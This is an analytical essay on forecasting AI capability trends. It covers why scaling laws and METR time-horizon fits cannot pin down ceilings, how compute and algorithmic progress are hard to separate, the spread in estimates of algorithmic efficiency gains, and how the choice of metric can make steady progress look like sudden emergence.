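
Curves showing steady growth, a coming plateau or runaway acceleration can all be drawn through the same measurements. The measurements can rule out the wrong curves only if those curves fit visibly worse. Statisticians call a quantity, such as a floor or the date of a bend, identified when curves with the wrong value for it fit visibly worse.

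Two invented scaling laws show how hard this can be. Let x be compute as a multiple of the smallest run:

1.7 + x^-0.10

1.5 + 1.2x^-0.08

| Compute (x) | Loss with floor 1.7 | Loss with floor 1.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.700 | 2.700 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.494 | 2.498 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 2.331 | 2.330 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 2.098 | 2.074 | 0.024 |
| 1 million | 1.951 | 1.897 | 0.054 |
| 1 billion | 1.826 | 1.729 | 0.097 |

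Between x = 1 and x = 100, the curves differ by less than 0.004, or about 0.15% of the loss. But the first reaches a loss of 1.9 at 9.8 million units of compute and the second at 0.92 million, a 10.6-fold difference. The second reaches 1.7 at about 5 billion units, while the first never falls that low.

A larger exponent can offset a higher floor because the slope of the curve depends on both. For each 2.7-fold increase in compute, the loss falls by roughly the exponent times the distance to the floor. At x = 1, that is 0.10 × 1.0 = 0.100 for the first curve and 0.08 × 1.2 = 0.096 for the second. Only the rate at which the slope flattens distinguishes the curves. By x = 100, the slopes have fallen to 0.063 and 0.066. Estimating the floor therefore requires measuring how the slope changes, which takes much better data than measuring the slope itself.

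How much better depends on the noise. If each run's loss had a random error of 2%, it would take more than a thousand runs, spread evenly over the range, to separate just these two curves by two standard errors. With an error of 0.1%, about four runs would be enough. A longer range also helps, since the gap exceeds 1% at x = 10,000, but a run that size needs 100 times as much compute as the largest in the original range.

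### Searching for every good fit

Mlodozeniec and Frei found a more extreme case of the same ambiguity. They generated ten points between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP with 2% noise, then fitted a law with one floor and one exponent. The errors of the two fits differed by less than 0.12%, but the compute they imply differed 74.6-fold at 300 times the largest run. The case was deliberately hard, because the curve behind the data switches from an exponent of 0.47 to one of 0.33 so that several different fits would do well. It shows that the ambiguity can be this large, but not that it usually is.

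Their standard for a good fit, an error within 1% of the lowest possible, is if anything too strict. With ten points and normally distributed errors, the data are only about 5% less probable under a fit 1% worse than the best. A conventional 95% interval includes fits under which the data are almost seven times less probable.

The fits that match the data well can all be wrong if the true curve has a different form from the fitted law. In the example, all the fits within 1% of the best put the loss at 3 × 10^23 FLOP between 0.12 and 0.24, but the formula that generated the data gives about 0.045. The exponent of the true curve changes, and the fitted law can approximate that change only by adding a floor, which the true curve doesn't have.

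The first difficulty with real data is finding the best fit. The standard method starts a local optimiser from each of a grid of initial guesses and keeps the best result. The version that Mlodozeniec and Frei tested used about 3,000 guesses. From each guess, the optimiser changes the constants in small steps until no small step improves the fit, so it can settle on a good fit and miss a better one. More guesses usually help, but on training runs for Meta's Llama 3, a grid of 32 did better than one of 3,125.

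Mlodozeniec and Frei replace this with a search that can prove how close its best fit is to the optimum. They rewrite the law so that raising any of its constants raises every prediction. Then they divide the possible values into boxes, each covering a range for every constant. Within a box, the lowest values give the lowest predictions and the highest values give the highest. For example, a box with floors from 1.65 to 1.7 and values of A from 1.1 to 1.2 has a lowest prediction of 2.75 at x = 1. If the observed loss there is 2.70, every curve in the box misses it by at least 0.05. Averaged over all runs, these unavoidable misses limit how well any curve in the box can fit. If that limit is worse than the best fit found so far, the search discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats, until the best fit is provably within a chosen distance of the optimum. A variant looks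 for the highest and lowest predictions that any good fit makes at a larger scale.

They also examined four real sets of 81 to 149 training runs, including the Chinchilla and Llama 3 data. Among fits at least as good as the standard one, estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146, again at 300 times the largest run. These ranges came from a local search, so the true ranges can only be wider. But they reflect poor optimisation as well as the limits of the data. The certified search showed that the standard fits were between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible. When the standard fit is poor, many other poor fits are at least as good, and a better optimiser would rule them out.

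The size of the excess gives a rough way to separate the two. With this many runs and normal errors, a fit 2% worse than the best makes the data two to four times less probable, so a 95% interval would still include it. Where the excess is that small, most of the disagreement is real ambiguity. A fit 180% worse is plainly wrong, and its range is a poor guide to what the data allow. Measuring the ambiguity alone would require running the certified search for the range of predictions on real data with the full five-constant law. At the necessary precision, this exceeded Mlodozeniec and Frei's computing budget. The figure of 146 is therefore not a fair estimate of the uncertainty in a carefully fitted scaling law.

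### A floor that depends on the formula

A better search for a formula's best-fitting values cannot show which formula to use. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, trained models of 46 million to 2.6 billion parameters to compare training algorithms, and fitted two laws to the same runs. A single power law gave a floor of about 1.05, while a law with two power-law terms, one shrinking quickly and one slowly, gave a floor of 0.11. The second law is a kind of broken power law, a curve whose exponent changes as scale increases.

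Ferbach and colleagues prefer the broken law because it explains 99.99% of the variation, against 99.7% for the single law, and they describe its floor as determined by the data. That seems too confident, because the comparison includes compute spent on embedding parameters. When they leave that compute out, as Kaplan's team did, both laws explain about 99.98% of the variation, yet their floors are still 0.99 and 0.11.

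A lower floor also doesn't necessarily mean that more improvement is within reach. In the broken law, the slow term makes up most of the loss at the largest scale, and halving it would take at least ten billion times the compute, so the term is almost a floor itself for any budget a company might have. With the published constants, the law with the lower floor predicts the higher loss at 300 times the compute of the largest run, about 2.08 against 2.00, and continues to do so until compute is more than a hundred million times that of the largest run. A forecaster who compared only the two floors would therefore be wrong about which law predicts the lower loss for every model anyone is likely to train.

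The single law's exponent also changed with the upper limit set on its floor, from 0.048 with the tightest limit to 0.074 with the loosest. The lower value is close to the 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found with no floor. Poor optimisation may again explain part of this change, because most of the fitted floors ended up well below the limits, and a limit that the best fit doesn't reach should not affect it.

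### When a ceiling becomes visible

For time horizons the equivalent question concerns the ceiling of an S-curve. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early, nearly exponential part of the curve practically unchanged, so early data can fix neither number. As the horizon grows, it falls behind the original exponential by a fraction equal to

horizon / ceiling

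When the S-curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential. At the inflection point, it is 50% below, a gap of only one doubling.

If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is the 12 hours that METR measured, a ceiling of 120 hours would have lowered it by 10% so far, and a ceiling of 1,200 hours by 1%. METR's tests are too noisy to detect differences that small. Data from several models past the inflection point would make the ceiling much easier to estimate, but by then a forecast of the slowdown would come too late to be much use. Fitting a ceiling earlier can put it too low, as when Ge and colleagues fitted one of about 200 minutes that later models exceeded.

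Researchers can sometimes identify a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues used the first half of a long reinforcement-learning run to predict the rest, including the flattening. They had a large set of test problems and a training recipe that stayed the same throughout, advantages that METR's chart lacks.

### Four futures for METR's trend

The LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tests the shape of METR's trend more directly. It treats METR's tasks like exam questions, giving each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty tends to rise with the time people need, but it varies so much among tasks of the same length that one a standard deviation harder than average is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times longer. The analysis assumes a trend in ability over time and estimates the trend, abilities and difficulties together.

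The author tried four shapes for the trend in ability, using METR's newer task suite with data up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. A linear trend makes the horizon grow exponentially, doubling every 4.3 months. A quadratic trend lets growth accelerate, a power law lets it speed up or slow down, and a saturating trend is an S-curve with a ceiling.

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon, mean date | 95% interval | 125-year horizon, mean date |
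|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | almost never | none | almost never |

(The one-month dates are later than METR's growth rates give for a working month of 167 hours. The post seems to count a calendar month of about 730 hours, which takes two more doublings.)

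The four shapes fitted about equally well, with nearly identical average errors in predicting success and failure. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, which is too little to settle the choice unless the scores are very precise. These scores may also be a weak test of shape, because the model lets each AI system's ability differ from the trend. Once fitted to some of GPT-5's results, the model can predict the rest well whichever trend it assumes. Leaving out whole AI systems, especially later ones, would be a harder test.

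The three growing curves differ by ten months on when models will reach a one-month horizon, and by two and a half years on when they will reach a 125-year horizon. Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview came after the data ended. Their long horizons make an early plateau less likely, but the margins of error are too wide to choose between the three growing curves.

The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, as some forecasters who expect acceleration predict. The estimated date hardly moved from its prior, the range of dates assumed before fitting the data. This is compatible with the poor fit of METR's earlier hyperbola, because a curve that shoots up soon should already fit the data badly, while one that shoots up in the distant future still looks like an exponential.

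Two weaknesses probably make the post's intervals too narrow. It treats the human times as exact, although Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, says that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have times from people who actually did them. The others are estimates, and a consistent error in them would bend the recent end of the trend, where the shapes differ most. AI coding tools also chose the priors, and the author did not test how much other choices would change the results. (The post's separate claim, that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold, hardly affects the comparison of shapes.)

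METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that models of this kind are unlikely to move its horizons outside their existing confidence intervals. This judgment covers how high the horizons are now but leaves the shape of the trend open.

### Would older data help?

A METR researcher, apparently Thomas Kwa, objected in the comments that most of the curves looked unlikely to fit METR's earlier measurements, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected a linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best.

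Merging METR's old and new data made the four shapes harder to tell apart by score, although a longer record could reasonably be expected to show more of the curve. When the author refitted all four to the merged data, the largest difference in score shrank from about six points to three. The longer record has a visible kink just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve follows well, so all four shapes had the same trouble fitting it. They also still gave different forecasts. The author thought it was probably better to leave the early models out.

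Tomas Korenblit then fitted two straight lines joined at a break, a model the author had skipped for lack of computing time. The slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14 at the break, in early 2024. The two-line model received 64% of the weight in a procedure that combines several models to predict as well as possible. This favours a sudden change over a smooth one, though the weight is not the probability that the model is true. The nearly eightfold rise in slope looks too large, because METR's horizons went from growing about 3-fold a year to 17-fold, which is less than a threefold rise in slope on a logarithmic scale.

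If there was a break, the older data are of little use for estimating the current trend. They predate reasoning models, and GPT-2's failures are not evidence of when reinforcement learning will stop improving models. The older data do show that the trend can change abruptly. The record since the break is short and nearly straight, so many different curves fit it.

### Saturation, or the step before a drop

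A general formula for broken power laws makes it clear why nobody can read the next break off the curve. Lee and colleagues give a version that Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2022. With a single break it is

y = c + a·x^-b · (1 + (x/e)^(1/s))^(−s·Δb)

where y is the error or loss, c is the floor, and e is the scale at which the break comes. Well below e, the last factor is almost exactly 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent b. Well above e, the exponent is b + Δb. The constant s sets how gradual the change is.

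Suppose Δb is 0.2, s is 0.5 and the break lies at 100 times the largest run so far. At the largest run, the coming break changes the distance to the floor by about 0.001%, far too little to measure. At 10,000 times the largest run, the distance is 60% smaller than the old trend predicts. If Δb were −0.2 instead, it would be 2.5 times as large as the old trend predicts. Measurements from the runs done so far can't distinguish the two cases.

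A flat stretch is the most confusing case. The error may be close to its floor, but Lee and colleagues point out that many scaling curves also start flat, near the error of a system that has learned nothing, and drop later. A test of long calculations could produce such a curve, because a model gets every answer wrong until it can do all the steps, and its score then rises quickly. On some curves, the error rises for a while before it falls again.

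The error level at a plateau sometimes shows whether the error can fall further. If a model does no better than guessing on a learnable task, the curve cannot be near its floor. If the error already matches the share of questions with wrong answer keys, there is nothing left to gain. Between these extremes, a plateau may be final or may precede another improvement, and the curve alone doesn't show which.

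Lee and colleagues built a system that learns to extrapolate from a huge number of artificial scaling curves. They chose to assume that a curve falling steadily would have no further breaks. They reasoned that almost anything could happen after a break, so allowing for one would make the predictions too vague and less accurate. This assumption is sensible for planning the next training run, but the resulting intervals are narrow partly because they exclude the breaks that would make a long-range forecast fail.

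### What forecasters bring to the data

When several curves fit equally well, a forecast depends mainly on how likely the forecaster thought each curve was before seeing the data. In the METR reanalysis, the three growing trends almost certainly reach a one-month horizon before the end of 2029, and the saturating trend almost certainly never does. The data barely favor either kind of trend, so someone who gives saturation a prior probability of 10% should put the chance of reaching the milestone by then at about 90%, while someone who gives it 50% should put the chance at about 50%.

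Knowledge of the mechanism can support priors, so they need not be arbitrary. An engineer who has seen the gains from several training recipes level off has reason to expect the same of the next one, even while its curve is still rising. An investor who knows that chip factories cannot expand fast enough has reason to expect slower growth, even though METR's chart does not yet show it. These arguments can be wrong, but people can check them against evidence other than the curve.

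Near-term forecasts depend much less on the curve's shape and ceiling. The two invented laws differ by only about 1% in loss at 100 times the largest run, and the three growing trends in the METR reanalysis reach the one-month horizon within a year of each other. A company planning its next model can mostly ignore the dispute over ceilings, but someone predicting the 2030s has to choose a position on it.

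## Does time, compute or better algorithms drive the trend?

When several curves fit the same record of AI capability, knowing what caused the gains can help to choose between them. If capability rises because developers keep adding compute, progress should slow when they can no longer add it so quickly, whereas a chip shortage might matter much less if the gains come from researchers' ideas. But compute, spending, research effort and calendar time have all increased together, so each explains past progress about equally well.

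### Inputs that grew together

In Ord's idealised example, compute grows 4-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year, and the time horizon doubles every 207 days. All three explanations in the table fit this history perfectly, so it cannot show which is right. Their forecasts differ only once compute growth changes, for example from 4-fold a year to 2-fold.

| What drives the time horizon | Doubling time so far (days) | If compute grows 2-fold a year | If compute stops growing |
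|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar alone | 207 | 207 | 207 |
| Compute, plus algorithms that improve 3-fold a year regardless | 207 | 287 | 468 |
| Compute, plus algorithms that improve only as fast as compute allows | 207 | 414 | growth dies away |

Statisticians call this problem collinearity. When two explanatory variables rise together, a regression cannot separate their effects, and a small change in the data or the formula can shift most of the estimated effect from one variable to the other. More years of data would not help much if both variables kept growing in the same way.

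### Moore's law and Wright's law

People who forecast the cost of manufactured goods have faced this problem for decades. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. A government that believes Wright's law therefore has a reason to buy a technology now rather than wait for it to get cheaper, as it could under Moore's law.

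Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws become indistinguishable when output grows exponentially. If

cost = B × e^(−mt) and cumulative output = A × e^(gt)

then solving the second equation for t and putting the result into the first gives

cost = B × (cumulative output / A)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law. For example, if cumulative output doubles every three years and cost halves every six, nobody can tell whether six years or two doublings of output halved the cost. The laws separate when the factories stop expanding. With annual output held constant from then on, Moore's law still predicts the next halving in six years, but Wright's law predicts it in about 13.

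Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested this on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. For a series of past dates, they fitted each law to the data up to that date and scored its predictions against later data. Wright's law did slightly better than Moore's law, but the two were close because output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A formula that used both time and cumulative output fitted the past well but predicted badly, which suggests that the data could not support separate estimates of the two effects. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that cumulative output grows even more smoothly than annual output, because good and bad years largely average out in a running total.

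Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, got round this problem by studying American military production during the Second World War. Battlefield needs set the level of output, which rose very fast and then fell. Ford's production of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed per vehicle kept declining. Across several data sets, one covering more than 500 products, growing experience and the passage of time each accounted for about half the fall in costs, though the effect of experience varied a lot between products.

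Wartime demand also removed the problem of reverse causation. In peacetime, lower prices raise sales and therefore cumulative output, so cost and cumulative output would be correlated even if manufacturers learned nothing from experience. AI has the same problem, because better models attract revenue and investment that pay for more compute.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

Without such a break in the data, a forecaster needs a theory of how the inputs are connected. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, supply one. They start from

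Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the multiplier for better algorithms, and F can be almost any smooth function. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by ε%, then

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

with all growth measured on a logarithmic scale. For algorithms, they use a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If algorithms improve too fast, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows down; if they improve too slowly, it picks up. It settles where the two grow equally fast, so that

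growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues expect most of this adjustment to take only months while compute is growing so quickly. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the equations combine into

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon, as long as ε stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε was constant from 2019 to 2025 because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates over that period, which would have been very unlikely if ε had been changing.

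That premise is now weaker. METR later estimated that horizons have doubled about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period. If compute growth stayed steady, something else must have sped up the trend, perhaps reinforcement learning making each unit of compute more productive. A slowdown in compute growth could still reduce horizon growth in proportion, but from a faster starting pace.

The model also assumes that compute for experiments, rather than labour, limits research, which rules out self-sustaining software progress. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues instead assume that labour provides about two-thirds of research input. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but this calculation assumes that staff grows only 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has. AI labour could grow far faster, and the result would then depend on how well labour can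 substitute for compute.

### A test with the algorithms held fixed

Comparing models in the same family can test one part of the theory without waiting for compute growth to change. These models use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so the comparison separates the effect of compute from that of time. Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They measured horizons for Llama on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other horizons from benchmark scores.

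If ε is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each family over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the points flattened at the top. Part of the flattening may come from Meta training every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its number of parameters. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by using the Chinchilla formula to calculate the least compute that could have reached each model's loss, and the shared slope then explained 95% of the variation.

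Some bending remained. A curve whose slope can decline fitted slightly better, at 97%. It also made the forecasts much more pessimistic, lengthening the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues don't treat the evidence as decisive, because it comes from only two families.

The test also cannot show whether algorithms would improve more slowly if compute growth slowed, because it compares models within a family. The forecast of a proportional slowdown depends on this link. They estimate ε at about 0.45, so ten times the compute with unchanged algorithms lengthens the horizon about 2.8-fold. In OpenAI's history, where algorithms improved as well, ten times the compute came with roughly ten times the horizon. More than half of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, therefore came from better algorithms.

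### The slowdown and its date

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The slowdown moves the forecast date of a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them falls in the slow years.

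Progress has already been faster than part of this projection. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6, even METR's original 207-day doubling time would bring the time horizon to a working month by spring 2028, about when the slowdown is projected to start. The slowdown would then mainly delay longer horizons. Going from a working month to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 3.6 doublings, or about two years at the 207-day rate and four if compute growth halves.

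Compute growth had not visibly slowed by late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were still increasing their compute spending 3- to 4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5-fold a year. Five years of growth at that rate would multiply it roughly 3,000-fold by 2030. If growth dropped to 2.2-fold a year for the last three of those years, the increase would be about 280-fold. If horizons grew in proportion to compute, as they roughly did at OpenAI, they would double three to four fewer times on the slower path.

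Spending beyond OpenAI's 2025 projections would bring the milestones forward. Twice the projected compute in every future year would add about one doubling of the horizon in total, but only faster compute growth after 2028 would remove the slowdown.

The main physical and financial limits push the dates back, but they affect different parts of the calculation. Electricity shortages or long construction times delay the use of chips that a company can already pay for. A memory chip shortage can raise the price of AI hardware, so the same budget buys less compute than Whitfill and colleagues assume. The budget shrinks if investors lose patience.

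A shortage of training data would reduce what developers gain from each unit of compute, so the horizon could grow more slowly even if compute kept growing. The forum post that introduced Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* predicts that data will run out between 2028 and 2031. But Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data limits would slow very rapid AI progress without stopping it from accelerating.

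### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Whitfill and colleagues use one multiplier, A, for models of every size, but the gain from some improvements depends on model size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers, the networks behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older type that reads text one token at a time. They trained small models of both kinds, with up to 29 million parameters, and measured the loss above an estimated floor of 1.9. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get within 3.4 nats of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 nats.

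The gap grows because the two scaling laws have different exponents. If the removable loss falls as C^−p for LSTMs and as C^−q for transformers, then a transformer can match an LSTM that used compute C while saving a factor proportional to

C^(1 − p/q)

When q is larger than p, this factor increases with compute. A developer could therefore train the same kind of transformer every year, increasing compute at the historical rate, and measure a growing efficiency gain over LSTMs without inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this gain would rise by about 63% a year for mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network processes each token. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

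Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs when they extrapolate to 2023 training budgets. The move to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, and Chinchilla's better balance of data and parameters adds another 3.7-fold. Both gains grow with compute, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. All the other changes add only 2.6-fold. In the small-scale experiments, the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain when combined, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying their separate effects.

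If this reconstruction is right, some of the progress usually credited to algorithms also required more compute. A compute slowdown would then reduce the measured gains from algorithms even if researchers kept inventing at the same pace. This gives a separate reason for the pessimism of Whitfill and colleagues, whose model has compute limiting the discovery of better algorithms rather than the benefit from existing ones.

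The extrapolation is very long. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude below the largest budgets considered. It also quotes a total gain of over 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP, apparently from an earlier version of the paper, which suggests how sensitive the total is to small changes in the fitted exponents. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs.

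Using the result to predict the 2030s has another problem. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four post-2017 improvements from a modern transformer, its scaling exponent hardly changed. The clearest experimental evidence of scale dependence therefore comes from replacing one old architecture, which developers have already done. The next architecture may bring another scale-dependent gain, but the experiments don't show that current improvements depend on scale in the same way.

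### From 3-fold to 60-fold a year

Even without the problem of scale, researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithms improve. The usual reference point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which multiplies the parameters and data in the Chinchilla formula by efficiency factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year. Its fit to language models from 2012 to 2023 implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about 3 each year.

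The method separates compute from time by using models of different sizes from the same year. But it assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that laboratories choose their compute and data knowing how good their own algorithms are. A laboratory with better algorithms may decide it needs less data. Models trained on less data will then perform surprisingly well, so the regression underestimates the effect of data and overestimates the effect of time. If the best laboratories also use the most data, the error is reversed.

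The possible error is large. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 93% when better algorithms were used with less data, and as 16.5% when they were used with more. He also notes that controlled experiments put the exponent on data at about 0.37, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so the rate could be nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would turn a 3-fold annual gain into one of about 13%. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

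Laboratories seem to differ in the way his objection requires. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 14% to 18% of differences in model performance to the developer. It also finds that, at the frontier, a roughly 5,000-fold increase in compute mattered much more than developers' individual advantages. This favours compute as the main driver, but the finding also comes from observed models and may suffer from the same selection effect.

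More recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of loss. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach each of several capability levels. An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gave a much lower figure. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP per run.

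| Source | What it compares | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data in small controlled runs | 1.57-fold | 1.49–1.65 (one standard error) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstructed gain over LSTMs, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | not given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Compute for a given loss | 3-fold | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Compute for a given time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2–37 |
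| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Compute for a given capability score | 6-fold | 2–50 |
| MIRI, median | Least compute to match an existing level | 16-fold | not given |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60-fold | not given |

(The wide range for Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues comes from Epoch AI, which recalculated it with newer data.)

Much of the spread comes from measuring different things. MIRI's figures describe catching up to existing models. A developer can do this by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, and estimates usually count only the small model's compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities using 3% of its training compute. Frontier developers can save compute this way only if a stronger model already exists. MIRI's figures also include gains from post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, while Ho,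 Besiroglu and colleagues left those gains out.

The estimate also depends on how the trends are summarized, since MIRI got both 16-fold and 60-fold from the same set. Some of these trends rest on very few models. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Extending that single comparison over a year implies a 5^12-fold gain, which is more than 200 million-fold. Difficult targets can also inflate an estimate. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that old methods can easily reach an easy target with more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little, while a hard target may be almost out of reach for old methods with any amount of compute.

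Close agreement can also be misleading when estimates aren't directly comparable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly 3- to 4-fold a year. Epoch AI's concerns training compute, the one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a guess, and the one from the earlier study of benchmark prices was made by removing hardware savings from the falling cost of running models.

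Much of the gain these studies measure may also come from better data rather than better algorithms. Millidge argues that most of it does, and a small-scale experiment by Patel and Han supports him. Six years of improvements to data sets cut the compute needed 12-fold, while improvements to model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both together cut it about 15-fold, less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give. Patel and Han caution that careful data selection may help small models more than large ones, and that much of the value of better recipes is that they make very large training runs possible.

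The estimate a forecaster chooses determines how much progress could continue without more compute. If physical compute has grown 4-fold a year, an annual algorithmic gain of 1.57-fold accounts for about 25% of the growth in effective compute, 3-fold for 44%, and 60-fold for 75%. Those shares would continue after compute stopped growing only if algorithms could keep improving at the same pace. Better data might allow this for a while, since filtering text takes less hardware than a larger training run, but there is a limit to how much developers can refine the same stock of web text.

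### Looking for a natural experiment

Whitfill suggests that researchers could settle the matter by randomly assigning compute or algorithms in experiments, or by finding an event that changed laboratories' compute without changing the quality of their algorithms.

Laboratories short of chips offer an imperfect test of whether compute limits the discovery of better algorithms. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. If compute is the limit, laboratories with few chips should fall further and further behind, whereas a constant lag would suggest that algorithms improve independently of compute. But a constant lag could also come from copying. A follower can read the leaders' papers and train on their models' outputs, in which case its progress depends partly on the leaders' compute. A shortage also gives staff a strong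 reason to work on efficiency, so it changes the algorithms as well as the compute.

The training pauses that developers made in 2026 over safety concerns look more like a sudden outside shock, but they were probably too short to reveal much. When compute grows 5-fold a year, two weeks of growth adds only about 6%, far too little to show up in METR's noisy horizons. A pause in one kind of training may also free chips for experiments or customers, so total research compute may not fall. The timing isn't random either, because a company is more likely to pause when its models have just become much more capable. It may also move researchers to safety work at the same time, which would slow other research for reasons unrelated to compute.

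Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over about a year in which training compute did not grow much, and thinks better data explains this more easily than algorithms that depend on scale. This counts against the idea that bigger training runs alone drive the trend. It is less of a problem for Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's theory, which also includes compute for experiments. That compute may have kept growing and helped produce the better data and methods. Separating these explanations would require yearly figures for experimental compute at several laboratories and a measure of how efficient their methods were at a fixed training budget.

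## Do the measures show how much capability remains?

Even if researchers established what drives the trend, a forecast of remaining capability would depend on how they measure capability, because the choice of measure can make steady improvement look like a plateau or runaway growth.

A hypothetical model writes answers one token at a time, and a single wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. If its loss on each token is L, it gets an answer of n tokens right with probability e^(−nL). Each new version of the model halves the loss.

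| Loss per token (nats) | Score on 20-token answers | Length of answer it gets right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.03% | 1.7 tokens |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 3.5 tokens |
| 0.1 | 14% | 7 tokens |
| 0.05 | 37% | 14 tokens |
| 0.025 | 61% | 28 tokens |
| 0.0125 | 78% | 55 tokens |
| 0.00625 | 88% | 111 tokens |

The underlying progress is regular, but the score makes it look like a breakthrough followed by a slowdown. The score hardly moves at first, then gains more than 20 points in each of two versions, and then flattens because it cannot pass 100%. The length in the last column has no cap and doubles with each version, so it shows steady exponential growth.

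### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

Researchers argued for years about jumps like the one in the score column. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. For example, GPT-3's scores on a set of arithmetic problems stayed near zero up to about 13 billion parameters and then rose sharply.

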